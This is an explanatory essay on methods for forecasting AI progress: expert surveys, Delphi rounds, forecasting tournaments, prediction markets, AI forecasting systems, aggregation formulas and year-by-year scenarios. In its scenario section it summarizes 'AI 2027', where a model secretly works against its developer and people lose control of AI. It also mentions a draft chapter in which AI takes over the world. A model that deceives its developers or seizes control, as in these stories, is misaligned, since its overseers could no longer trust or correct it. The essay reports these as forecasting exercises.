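Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Forecasts based on task horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made the developers somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same projections of computing power. The developers say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results, and they admit they may have been unconsciously biased.

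Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of both the forecasters and the AI companies test influential models and compare them with events as they happen. To make that possible, developers should publish each model's date for the final milestone and what it implies for the next year or two, such as the coding uplift in 2027.

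## Asking experts and forecasters

A model of AI progress still needs numbers that nobody has measured, such as how capable an AI system must be before a company can do without its programmers. Many questions about society have no usable model. In both cases forecasters have to ask people, and the answers depend heavily on whom they ask and how.

Suppose a labor ministry wants to know how many clerical jobs will disappear by 2032. AI researchers have a good idea of what the next models will do, but few have tried to get a large employer to change its software. Office managers and labor economists know more about employers but may have an outdated picture of AI. Superforecasters may know less about both subjects, but they have shown that they can turn scattered evidence into accurate probabilities. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites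 a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This is a large advantage, but 300 days is much less than six years. The ministry should therefore ask people from each group and look at their answers separately before combining them.

Forecasting by asking experts doesn't necessarily require many people. Fifty researchers who read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding fifty more like them won't correct those mistakes. A large sample is more useful for finding out what a whole profession believes.

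Each person should give a range as well as a central estimate. Murphy and colleagues, who run the LEAP panel, ask experts for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile on most numerical questions. They estimate that 51% of the total variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, which a survey that collected only central estimates would have missed.

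Prizes for accuracy work well if questions resolve within months. For a question about 2032, organizers can pay a flat fee, reward accuracy on short-range questions in the same survey, or use reciprocal scoring. They also have to decide whether to show participants one another's reasons. Someone else's explanation can supply a missing fact, but people may also copy whoever sounds most confident. If everyone answers privately first, organizers at least have a record of what each person thought before the discussion.

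### A Delphi round

For their 1964 Delphi study, Gordon and Helmer sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. In the first, they asked the science panel to name breakthroughs that were both badly needed and feasible within fifty years, which produced a list of 49. In the second, the panelists gave probabilities for when each would happen.

The third questionnaire reported the median dates and the spread of answers, and asked people who disagreed with the majority to explain why. The fourth summarized the arguments without naming who had made them, and asked for new estimates where opinions still differed.

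The range of answers usually narrows from one round to the next. Panelists may have learned something, or they may be moving toward the median just because it is the median. An organizer could test this by showing half the panel only the figures and the other half the figures with reasons. If both halves converge equally, the reasons probably had little effect. The organizer also has considerable influence, since a badly summarized argument is unlikely to persuade anyone.

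### A one-off survey

The forecasts of 2047 and 2116 discussed earlier come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. It invited people who had published the year before in any of six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, so the survey could cover many topics without taking hours. Respondents answered once and did not see one another's answers.

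With so many replies, chance would shift a percentage by only about two points on a question that every respondent answered. The 85% who didn't reply are a much bigger source of uncertainty. Suppose 40% of the respondents expect some milestone by 2035, but only 20% of the others do. Then 23% of all the invited researchers expect it, and more replies from the same kind of people would not bring the survey's 40% any closer to that figure.

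The invitation list also left out engineers who build AI models at companies but don't publish, and most of the economists who study how firms adopt technology. A doctoral student with one paper counted as much as the head of a laboratory. The survey is good evidence of what publishing AI researchers think, at least those willing to answer, but weaker evidence about when AI will change employment.

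### A persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction would agree after a long argument. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

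The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts as they went. They also predicted what other participants would say, and the organizers offered bonuses to people who did this accurately and wrote persuasive explanations.

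The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. Yet people who were very worried about AI and people who were not gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, according to a passage from the full study that a reader quotes under the announcement. The outcomes of those questions will therefore do little to show who is right about extinction.

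Participants may have failed to converge because their disagreement was too fundamental for argument to settle, but the format may also have contributed. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. They had about a dozen teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed inadequate for such complicated subjects. A smaller group that met in person might have come closer to agreement, though its members would also have felt more social pressure to agree.

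### A standing panel

LEAP has surveyed its experts monthly since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, rather than drawing a random sample. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, for comparison.

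The first three surveys, or waves, covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their forecasts, averaging 92 words each. These explanations show whether experts who gave the same number had the same reasons.

Experts expected more progress than the public did, so the choice of respondents matters. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. For the share of work hours that AI would assist, the medians were 18% and 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Among the experts, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy gave similar forecasts. Someone running a survey on a small budget could therefore probably leave out one of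 these professions without changing the median much. However, these experts are all prominent people whom officials might consult, and less prominent members of the same professions may differ more.

A standing panel also tracks opinion better than repeated surveys. Most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had not answered its 2022 survey, so the shift in forecast dates between the two could partly reflect the change in respondents. If LEAP's median moves, the panelists are more likely to have changed their minds, provided most of them are still answering.

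### Selection, anchoring and fatigue

In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who signed up rather than what experts know. The organizers could check this by comparing experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't. One commenter on the announcement suggested adding a third group, such as academics from unrelated fields, who would give up about as much time as the experts.

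Dropouts can also skew the results. About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If skeptics get bored and leave sooner than worried people do, the median risk estimate will rise even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing the first and last answers of the same people, as Gordon and Helmer did with their panel on war, avoids this problem.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when answering in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An institute staff member thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probability. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the sixfold gap between the two groups.

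LEAP's forecast about work hours may have a similar problem. Its panelists saw a starting figure of 2%, which was later revised to 4.1%. Their median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the figure they saw, but only a little over four times the revised one. Experts who reasoned from growth might have said 37% if they had seen the revised figure, while those who had a particular level in mind would still have said 18%. Repeating the question with the revised figure would show which approach they took.

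Fatigue is harder to detect than dropping out, because tired people may keep answering. One tournament participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and said the effort wore down their motivation. In a monthly panel, likely signs of fatigue are shorter explanations, more round numbers and more answers copied from the previous month. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers explained the public's lower forecasts. They compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

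### Prediction markets and Metaculus

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 10 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 10%. Anyone with a better estimate can make money by trading, and their trades move the price toward that estimate.

Prediction markets work badly for long questions because traders have to wait for their money. Suppose you are sure that an event priced at 10 cents has a 3% chance of happening. You can bet against it for 90 cents and expect to get back 97 cents on average, a return of 7.8%. If the contract settles in a month, this is an excellent investment, and traders will quickly push the price down. If it settles in five years, the return is 1.5% a year, and a savings account may well pay more. The price can stay at 10 cents even if every trader knows it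 is too high. A market that pays interest on people's stakes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since traders could still earn more from contracts that settle sooner.

Astral Codex Ten explains that a market on a conditional question has to refund everyone if the condition is never met, so traders may tie up their money with no chance of a profit.

Metaculus avoids locking up money because most of its forecasters compete for points. It publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so that people who forecast years ago and never came back have less influence. Metaculus reports that this median has placed in the top ten on its own leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. But someone who makes a careless forecast about 2032 won't lose any points for years. Anyone can also take part, so it is unclear whose opinion the median represents. A standing panel costs more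 to run, but its organizers know who answered and can ask them why.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems use language models to search for news and data, estimate probabilities and combine the results of several attempts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch's AI system produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At that price, a forecaster can ask the same question in many wordings and see how much the answer changes.

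The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions from data series such as stock prices and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly sooner than projected, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from markets and platforms.

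"Indistinguishable" means that the difference could easily be due to chance. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, and the institute says its adjustment for differences in question difficulty becomes less reliable as time passes. It planned to question superforecasters again in the fall of 2026.

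*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the age of the data. It also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams have consistently done better than individuals in experiments. It argues that many of the supposed market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about looking up data. Finally, it notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices when the model was given those prices. A system could therefore score well by copying the market, which would not work for most questions about AI in 2032 because they have no busy market.

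The objections about stale answers and solitary work apply much less to Metaculus's own comparisons, which use new questions and professional forecasters chosen for their track records. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

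100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged about −20, so on a typical yes-or-no question they assigned the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026, their average was −1.25.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction. Either side could therefore have a modest advantage, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in earlier rounds in its reply, and that argument is now out of date. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. Adding more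 bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on the system and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares results like these to exhibition matches.

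### Long and conditional questions

All of these results come from short-range forecasts. The Cup covers four months, and the questions in Metaculus's spring comparison resolved within about five months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly the shortest-range ones. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so none of their forecasts for more than two years ahead could have been checked by July 2026.

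Skill at forecasting a few months ahead may help with longer-range questions, because both require finding relevant cases and judging how reliable the evidence is. But over four months, predicting little change often works, and an AI system can check the latest news just before it forecasts. Both help less over six years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many forecasters in a LEAP survey thought AI did well where data were plentiful but struggled with geopolitical questions where data were scarce. Questions about how society will respond to AI often have little data too.

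Conditional forecasts may be a separate weakness of AI systems. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed to misunderstand what a condition was. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They also said that telling an AI system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't work well, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow from that progress.

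The labor ministry would want to know what a retraining program would *cause*, which is even harder to test because, as with Iklé's car, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization, to get around this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, then compare an AI system's forecast of the effect with what happens. Nobody knows yet whether skill at forecasting effects in the game carries over to real policies.

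Researchers could test long-range skill directly by having an AI system forecast events between 2016 and 2022, but they would need a capable model trained only on text from before 2016. Today's models were trained on text about those years, and instructing them to disregard it is not a reliable safeguard. The alternative is to record AI systems' forecasts for 2032 in 2026, next to those of experts and superforecasters, and check them when 2032 arrives.

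## Combining forecasts into one

A ministry that asks twenty experts for a forecast usually wants a single one to plan its budget around. Combining the experts' forecasts, which is called *aggregation*, is generally safer than picking one expert, because nobody knows in advance who will be right and the experts' separate errors partly cancel.

How much they cancel depends on how much the experts have in common. Suppose each expert's forecast of a date is typically off by ten years. If n experts' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, then

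typical error of the average = 10 years × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the average of 25 forecasts is typically off by only two years. With a correlation of 0.5, it is typically off by 7.2 years, and asking a thousand experts would reduce that only to 7.1. The experts share the remaining error, perhaps because they all trust the same misleading benchmark.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides the possible gain from combining forecasts into less random noise, less bias and more information. Plain averaging is good at removing noise. Removing a shared bias, or making full use of information spread across forecasters, requires a further adjustment, which can also make the forecast worse.

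### Three ways to average

Suppose three experts put the chance of some event by 2032 at 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is the sum of these forecasts divided by three, or 17.3%. The median is the middle value, 10%.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

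pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

Here the odds are 1/49, 1/9 and 2/3. Their product is about 0.0015, and its cube root gives pooled odds of 0.115, or a probability of 10.3%. Averaging the three logits and converting back gives the same answer.

If the most skeptical expert said 0.1% instead of 2%, the mean would fall only to 16.7% and the median would stay at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 4.0%. This sensitivity is useful if the expert knows something the others don't, but harmful if the expert is careless with small numbers. A single answer of 0% would make the result zero whatever the others said, so the organizer has to set a minimum above zero for each answer.

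Whether to use the mean of the probabilities or the geometric mean of odds depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. If one of them is right, and it is equally likely to be either, the chance is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, which is the mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The mean is also right for combining models that can't both be true, such as one in which task horizons keep doubling at a steady rate and one in which the doublings speed up. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when each expert has seen part of the evidence and nobody is simply wrong.

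The choice of formula often matters little. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the mean had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.) Giving more weight to people who had updated recently improved the geometric mean's score to 0.116, a bigger gain than switching formulas. Only resolved questions could be scored, so this is mainly evidence about shorter-range forecasts.

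### Extremizing

Imagine five people who each start from even odds, find a different piece of evidence and conclude that an event is 60% likely. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so someone who had all five would put the odds at 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Every kind of average gives 60%. *Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the combined probability away from 50%. The usual formula raises the odds to a power a:

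extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

An exponent of 1 changes nothing. The table applies two larger exponents to the forecasts of 2%, 10% and 40%.

| Rule | No extremizing | a = 1.5 | a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue that forecasters sensibly keep their probabilities closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, some of which other members of the group have. They also argue that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean toward 50%, since someone judging an event whose real chance is 99% can be at most one point too high but may be far too low. This doesn't affect the median, which therefore needs less correction.

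Their data come from a tournament in which nearly 2,000 people forecast international events. On 80 questions, the best exponent for the median was 1.78 among people who rated themselves more expert on a question and 2.34 among the rest. For the mean, the best exponents were 2.43 and 3.08. Extremizing the less expert group's mean improved its Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139, slightly better than the 0.148 the more expert group reached. The researchers chose the exponents using the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

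Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a method that averages log odds and then extremizes the result. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the method beat several widely used alternatives. This is good evidence for extremizing on questions about world politics that settle within months. Questions in Baron and colleagues' tournament stayed open for an average of 56 days.

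Extremizing could easily make forecasts about AI several years ahead worse. With an exponent of 2.5, two of the combined forecasts in the table fall to 0.4%, well below the lowest figure any expert gave. Forecasts that low could be right if the experts had separate evidence pointing the same way, but they would be hard to defend if the experts had read the same papers or had already exchanged arguments in a Delphi study.

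The formula also treats 50% as the starting point. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that if each forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, an average of differing forecasts is underconfident because it is too close to the base rate, which may be far from 50%. In their example, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters evidently have some reason to think rain is more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. With an exponent of 1.5, the formula lowers it to 22%, while moving the log odds away from the base rate by the same factor raises it to 36%.

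The same correction reverses the direction of the adjustment in our example. If events like this one happen 5% of the time, an exponent of 1.5 raises the geometric mean of odds from 10.3% to 14.5% instead of lowering it to 3.7%. For an unprecedented event, reasonable people may disagree about the base rate, and therefore about which way to extremize.

Baron and colleagues expect questions to need less extremizing when nobody has the missing information, which is true of much that will happen by 2032. They also found cases in which the best exponent was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were already too extreme. None of this evidence would justify choosing an exponent above 1 for a multi-year forecast without results from the same panel on similar questions.

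 The safer default is to publish the combined forecast unchanged.

### Weighting by track record

An organizer can also give accurate forecasters more influence. If the weights w add up to one, the weighted mean is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Giving half the weight to the expert who said 40%, and a quarter to each of the others, raises the mean from 17.3% to 23%.

Few people have a long-range record, so organizers have to base the weights on short-range accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risks. Weighting by accuracy would therefore hardly have changed the combined estimate. Short-range skill may still help at long range, but nobody can check the long-range estimates yet.

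A forecaster's record on the same subject is probably more useful than a general one. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* finds that accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter ranges. An organizer without such records can weight everyone equally and drop forecasts that people haven't updated for a long time.

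### Combining dates

When experts each give a probability distribution over dates, there are two ways to average them. Averaging probabilities means taking each year and averaging the chances the experts give it. Averaging quantiles means averaging the dates by which each expert sees a 25% chance, then doing the same for 50%, and so on.

Suppose one expert thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and another thinks the same of 2037 to 2041. In the table, each year means the start of that year.

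| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance by | 2029 | 2033 |
| 50% chance by | Anywhere from 2031 to 2037 | 2034 |
| 75% chance by | 2039 | 2035 |
| Chance by 2032 | 50% | 0% |

Both methods give an average date of 2034. But averaging quantiles puts the whole distribution between 2032 and 2036, when neither expert thinks the milestone can arrive. A ministry using this forecast would see no need to prepare before 2032, even though one of its experts is certain the milestone will have arrived by then.

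*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. It still favors quantiles, partly on evidence from economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, which mostly look no more than a year or two ahead. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgment and found that averaging quantiles produced distributions that were too narrow. A test at the 5% level would reject their accuracy in 28 of the studies, when chance alone would produce two or three rejections.

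Averaging quantiles is reasonable if the experts broadly agree and differ mostly because of noise. But on AI they often disagree about how the world works, and in LEAP's surveys disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation. Averaging probabilities keeps that half. If the experts' distributions differed only in where they were centered, averaging quantiles would discard it and make the range about 30% narrower.

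Publishing only the median date also hides disagreement. If six members of an 11-person panel give 2029 as their even-odds date and five give 2039, the median is 2029. If one of the six switches to 2039, the median jumps to 2039, even though the panel's average chance of arrival by 2032 might fall only from 55% to 45%. A chart of everyone's dates would show readers the two camps and the gap between their dates.

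### Recalibration

If a panel has made the same kind of error many times, an organizer can estimate the error and correct for it. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about the state of American democracy, has enough past forecasts to do this. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compared the experts' forecasts of 69 bad events with what happened. The experts gave these events an average chance of 45%, but only 22% occurred.

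The size of the error depended on how likely the experts thought the event was. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. Subtracting 23 points from every forecast would be a poor correction, so Little fitted a smooth curve relating the median forecast to the chance that the event occurred. The curve turns a forecast of 50% into 14% and one of 70% into 41%, but leaves the highest forecasts almost unchanged.

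Individual forecasts had an average squared error of 0.20. The error was 0.17 for the median, 0.14 for corrected individual forecasts, and 0.10 for the corrected median. Little appears to have fitted and tested the correction curve on the same events, so 0.10 is probably too low. Many of the outcomes were also linked because they depended on the same elections and president. Only settled events could be scored, which left out longer-range questions such as whether Donald Trump would try to stay in power after January 2029.

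Recalibration assumes that the old error will continue. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives a corrected expert forecast of a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator will refuse to concede in 2026. Metaculus forecasters give a similar 17%, which is reassuring. But 11 of the 37 threats to democracy that the group tracks on Metaculus for 2025 and 2026 had already occurred by August 2026. That share can't be compared directly with the earlier 22%, because the questions are different. But if such events have become more common, a correction based on calmer years will lower the forecasts too much.

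The group also asked what would follow if certain events happened. It had no past conditional forecasts to compare with outcomes, so it left the answers uncorrected and warned that they were probably too pessimistic. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) explains that the group reported means for these questions because the means for a set of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, which separate medians often don't.

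AI forecasters have no comparable record that an organizer could use to correct their forecasts. Their forecasts for 2025 erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and revenue, so an organizer would need a separate record, covering several years, for each kind of question.

### Joining a trend and a panel

If a forecaster has both a trend projection and a panel's judgment, it is better to start from the trend and ask the panel what could make it wrong than to average the two. The panelists have probably looked at the trend already, so averaging would count it twice.

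Some evidence supports this order. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median made forecasts considerably more accurate, but the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend. The resolved questions covered periods of up to about three years, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules tend to predict well. In the study of energy costs described earlier, models based on past data also did better than experts.

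Suppose the trend suggests that 40% of a country's employers will use AI for clerical work in 2030. The forecaster writes this down, with its range, before consulting anyone. The panel then has to name specific reasons for departing from it, and give each a probability and a size. It might see a 40% chance of a strict liability law that would lower the share by 15 points, and a 20% chance of much simpler software that would raise it by 10. If the effects simply add, the expected adjustment is

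0.4 × (−15) + 0.2 × 10 = −4 points,

and the central forecast becomes 36%. Either event would move the result by much more than four points, so the range should usually become wider as well.

A reason justifies adjusting a trend forecast only if the trend doesn't already reflect it. For example, employers' slow reorganization has been holding adoption back for years, so subtracting more for it makes sense only if it is about to hold adoption back further. Writing down the reasons also makes it harder to adjust a forecast for bad ones. Company planners sometimes move a statistical forecast toward a target set by senior managers, which is hard to justify in writing.

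The forecaster should save the trend forecast, each adjustment and the final figure. If the share in 2030 turns out to be 31%, the trend was off by nine points and the adjusted forecast by five, so the adjustments helped. But if the liability law never passed, the panel moved the forecast in the right direction for the wrong reason. One case proves little, but after a few dozen the forecaster can compare the average error with and without adjustments, and see which kinds of reason led to better forecasts.

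## Writing a year-by-year scenario

Someone writing a scenario has to work out how events affect each other, because they all happen in the same world and in some order. For example, a strict new liability law might discourage companies from writing simpler software at all. Adding up the separate effects of the law and the software assumes that neither affects the other.

### Working forward from the present

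*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, is a history of the next five years. Kokotajlo described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on to 2026. He pointed out that most storytellers start with an ending and arrange events to reach it. Working forward makes it harder to fit events to an ending, though a writer who already expects a certain ending may still drift toward it.

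Kokotajlo based his numbers on trends, mostly Ajeya Cotra's projections of computing costs, which he sped up somewhat. By 2025 in the story, training a very large model takes a tenth of the computing it took in 2020, and computing costs a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. He then asked what companies, governments and users would do with such models. In the story, chatbots cause enormous hype in 2023 but remain unreliable. In 2024 the largest models stop growing, the United States and China fight over chips, and AI propaganda spreads. Developers then get better results by letting models run for longer, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. By then the internet has split into ideological territories, each with its own censorship.

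Kokotajlo and three co-authors used the same procedure for AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments, and got comments from over 100 people. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the text more entertaining.

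The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2026, AI makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and the company has a superhuman coder a month later. By autumn OpenBrain depends on a model that is secretly working against it, and a whistleblower tells the press. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and people lose control of AI, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in charge.

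Numbers make it easier to find steps that don't fit together. For 2026, the scenario gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs, so investors have to provide at least $5 billion just to cover the computing. The writer should ask who these investors are and what they expect in return. *What 2026 looks like* described AI friends that play video games with their users. In Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo says he should have done more rough arithmetic on this idea. Processing video is expensive, and the feature would have brought in little extra revenue.

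Sometimes a writer finds a weak step and can't repair it. Kokotajlo admitted in 2021 that he had often written something implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. If he had marked those places in the text, readers would have known where to look first.

### What the method offers

One of Kokotajlo's main claims is that writing a scenario raises questions nobody has asked. In his story, by 2026 hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, and many were asking about the chatbots' feelings. Companies were retraining the chatbots whenever an answer caused offense. This made him wonder what chatbots would eventually say about themselves, and he told Collier that he would not have thought of the question otherwise. This is a reason to try scenarios, but it doesn't show that they work better, because interviews like those used to build conditional trees can also turn up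 new questions.

He also says that writing out a possibility can change how plausible it seems. It may look crazy until each step turns out to make sense, or it may look reasonable until the writer finds plot holes that they can't fix. Finding such a hole is much better evidence than finding none, because a story without holes may only show that its author is inventive. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* looks for these holes in policy proposals by trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals for managing advanced AI would fail this test.

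A scenario also gives people specific claims to disagree about. Without one, they might argue about whether progress will be "fast" or "slow" while meaning different things by those words. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in its work and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

However, a scenario can show where people disagree without helping to settle who is right. Kokotajlo later revealed that in his unfinished chapter for 2027, AI took over the world. He expected vast structures for collecting the Sun's energy to follow soon afterwards. A reader who expected AGI in the mid-2030s objected that this was too fast. Kokotajlo asked if they also disagreed about anything before the end of 2026, but the reader discussed only later events. The published chapters therefore couldn't show which of them was right.

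### Detail makes a story less likely

A whole scenario, like Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984, is much less likely to come true than any one of its parts. If it makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet each new detail can make the story more convincing, because it helps readers picture the events and see how one leads to another.

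Working forward doesn't avoid this problem. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones happened, the chance that all ten happen is still 11%. Claims that depend on a common cause, such as fast technical progress, tend to come true or fail together. This can raise the chance that the whole story is right, but never above the chance of its least likely claim.

Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and regards scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasting. His co-author similarly argues in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that although vague statements are more likely to be true, working out the details is valuable even if the particular story is unlikely. This is a good reply as long as readers judge the claims one by one, because a scenario that is almost certainly wrong as a whole can still contain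 a good set of forecasts. In the example with ten independent claims, there is a 68% chance that at least eight are true.

How much an early mistake damages the rest of a scenario depends on how much the later events needed the earlier one. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, developers create AI assistants by training models on games, starting with the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. In reality, an AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, and developers later built assistants by training models on coding, mathematics and web research. Assistants still arrived at about the time Kokotajlo predicted, even though developers trained them differently.

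### Mode and median

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a mode, the most likely year for the milestone to arrive. Many readers took it for a median, the date by which the authors thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. The mode and median often differ in forecasts of inventions, because a milestone can arrive decades late but can't arrive before today.

Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving that year, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The forecaster thinks there is a 77% chance that the milestone will come after 2027.

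When the team started writing, the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median. By publication, his median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about one future in five would move faster.

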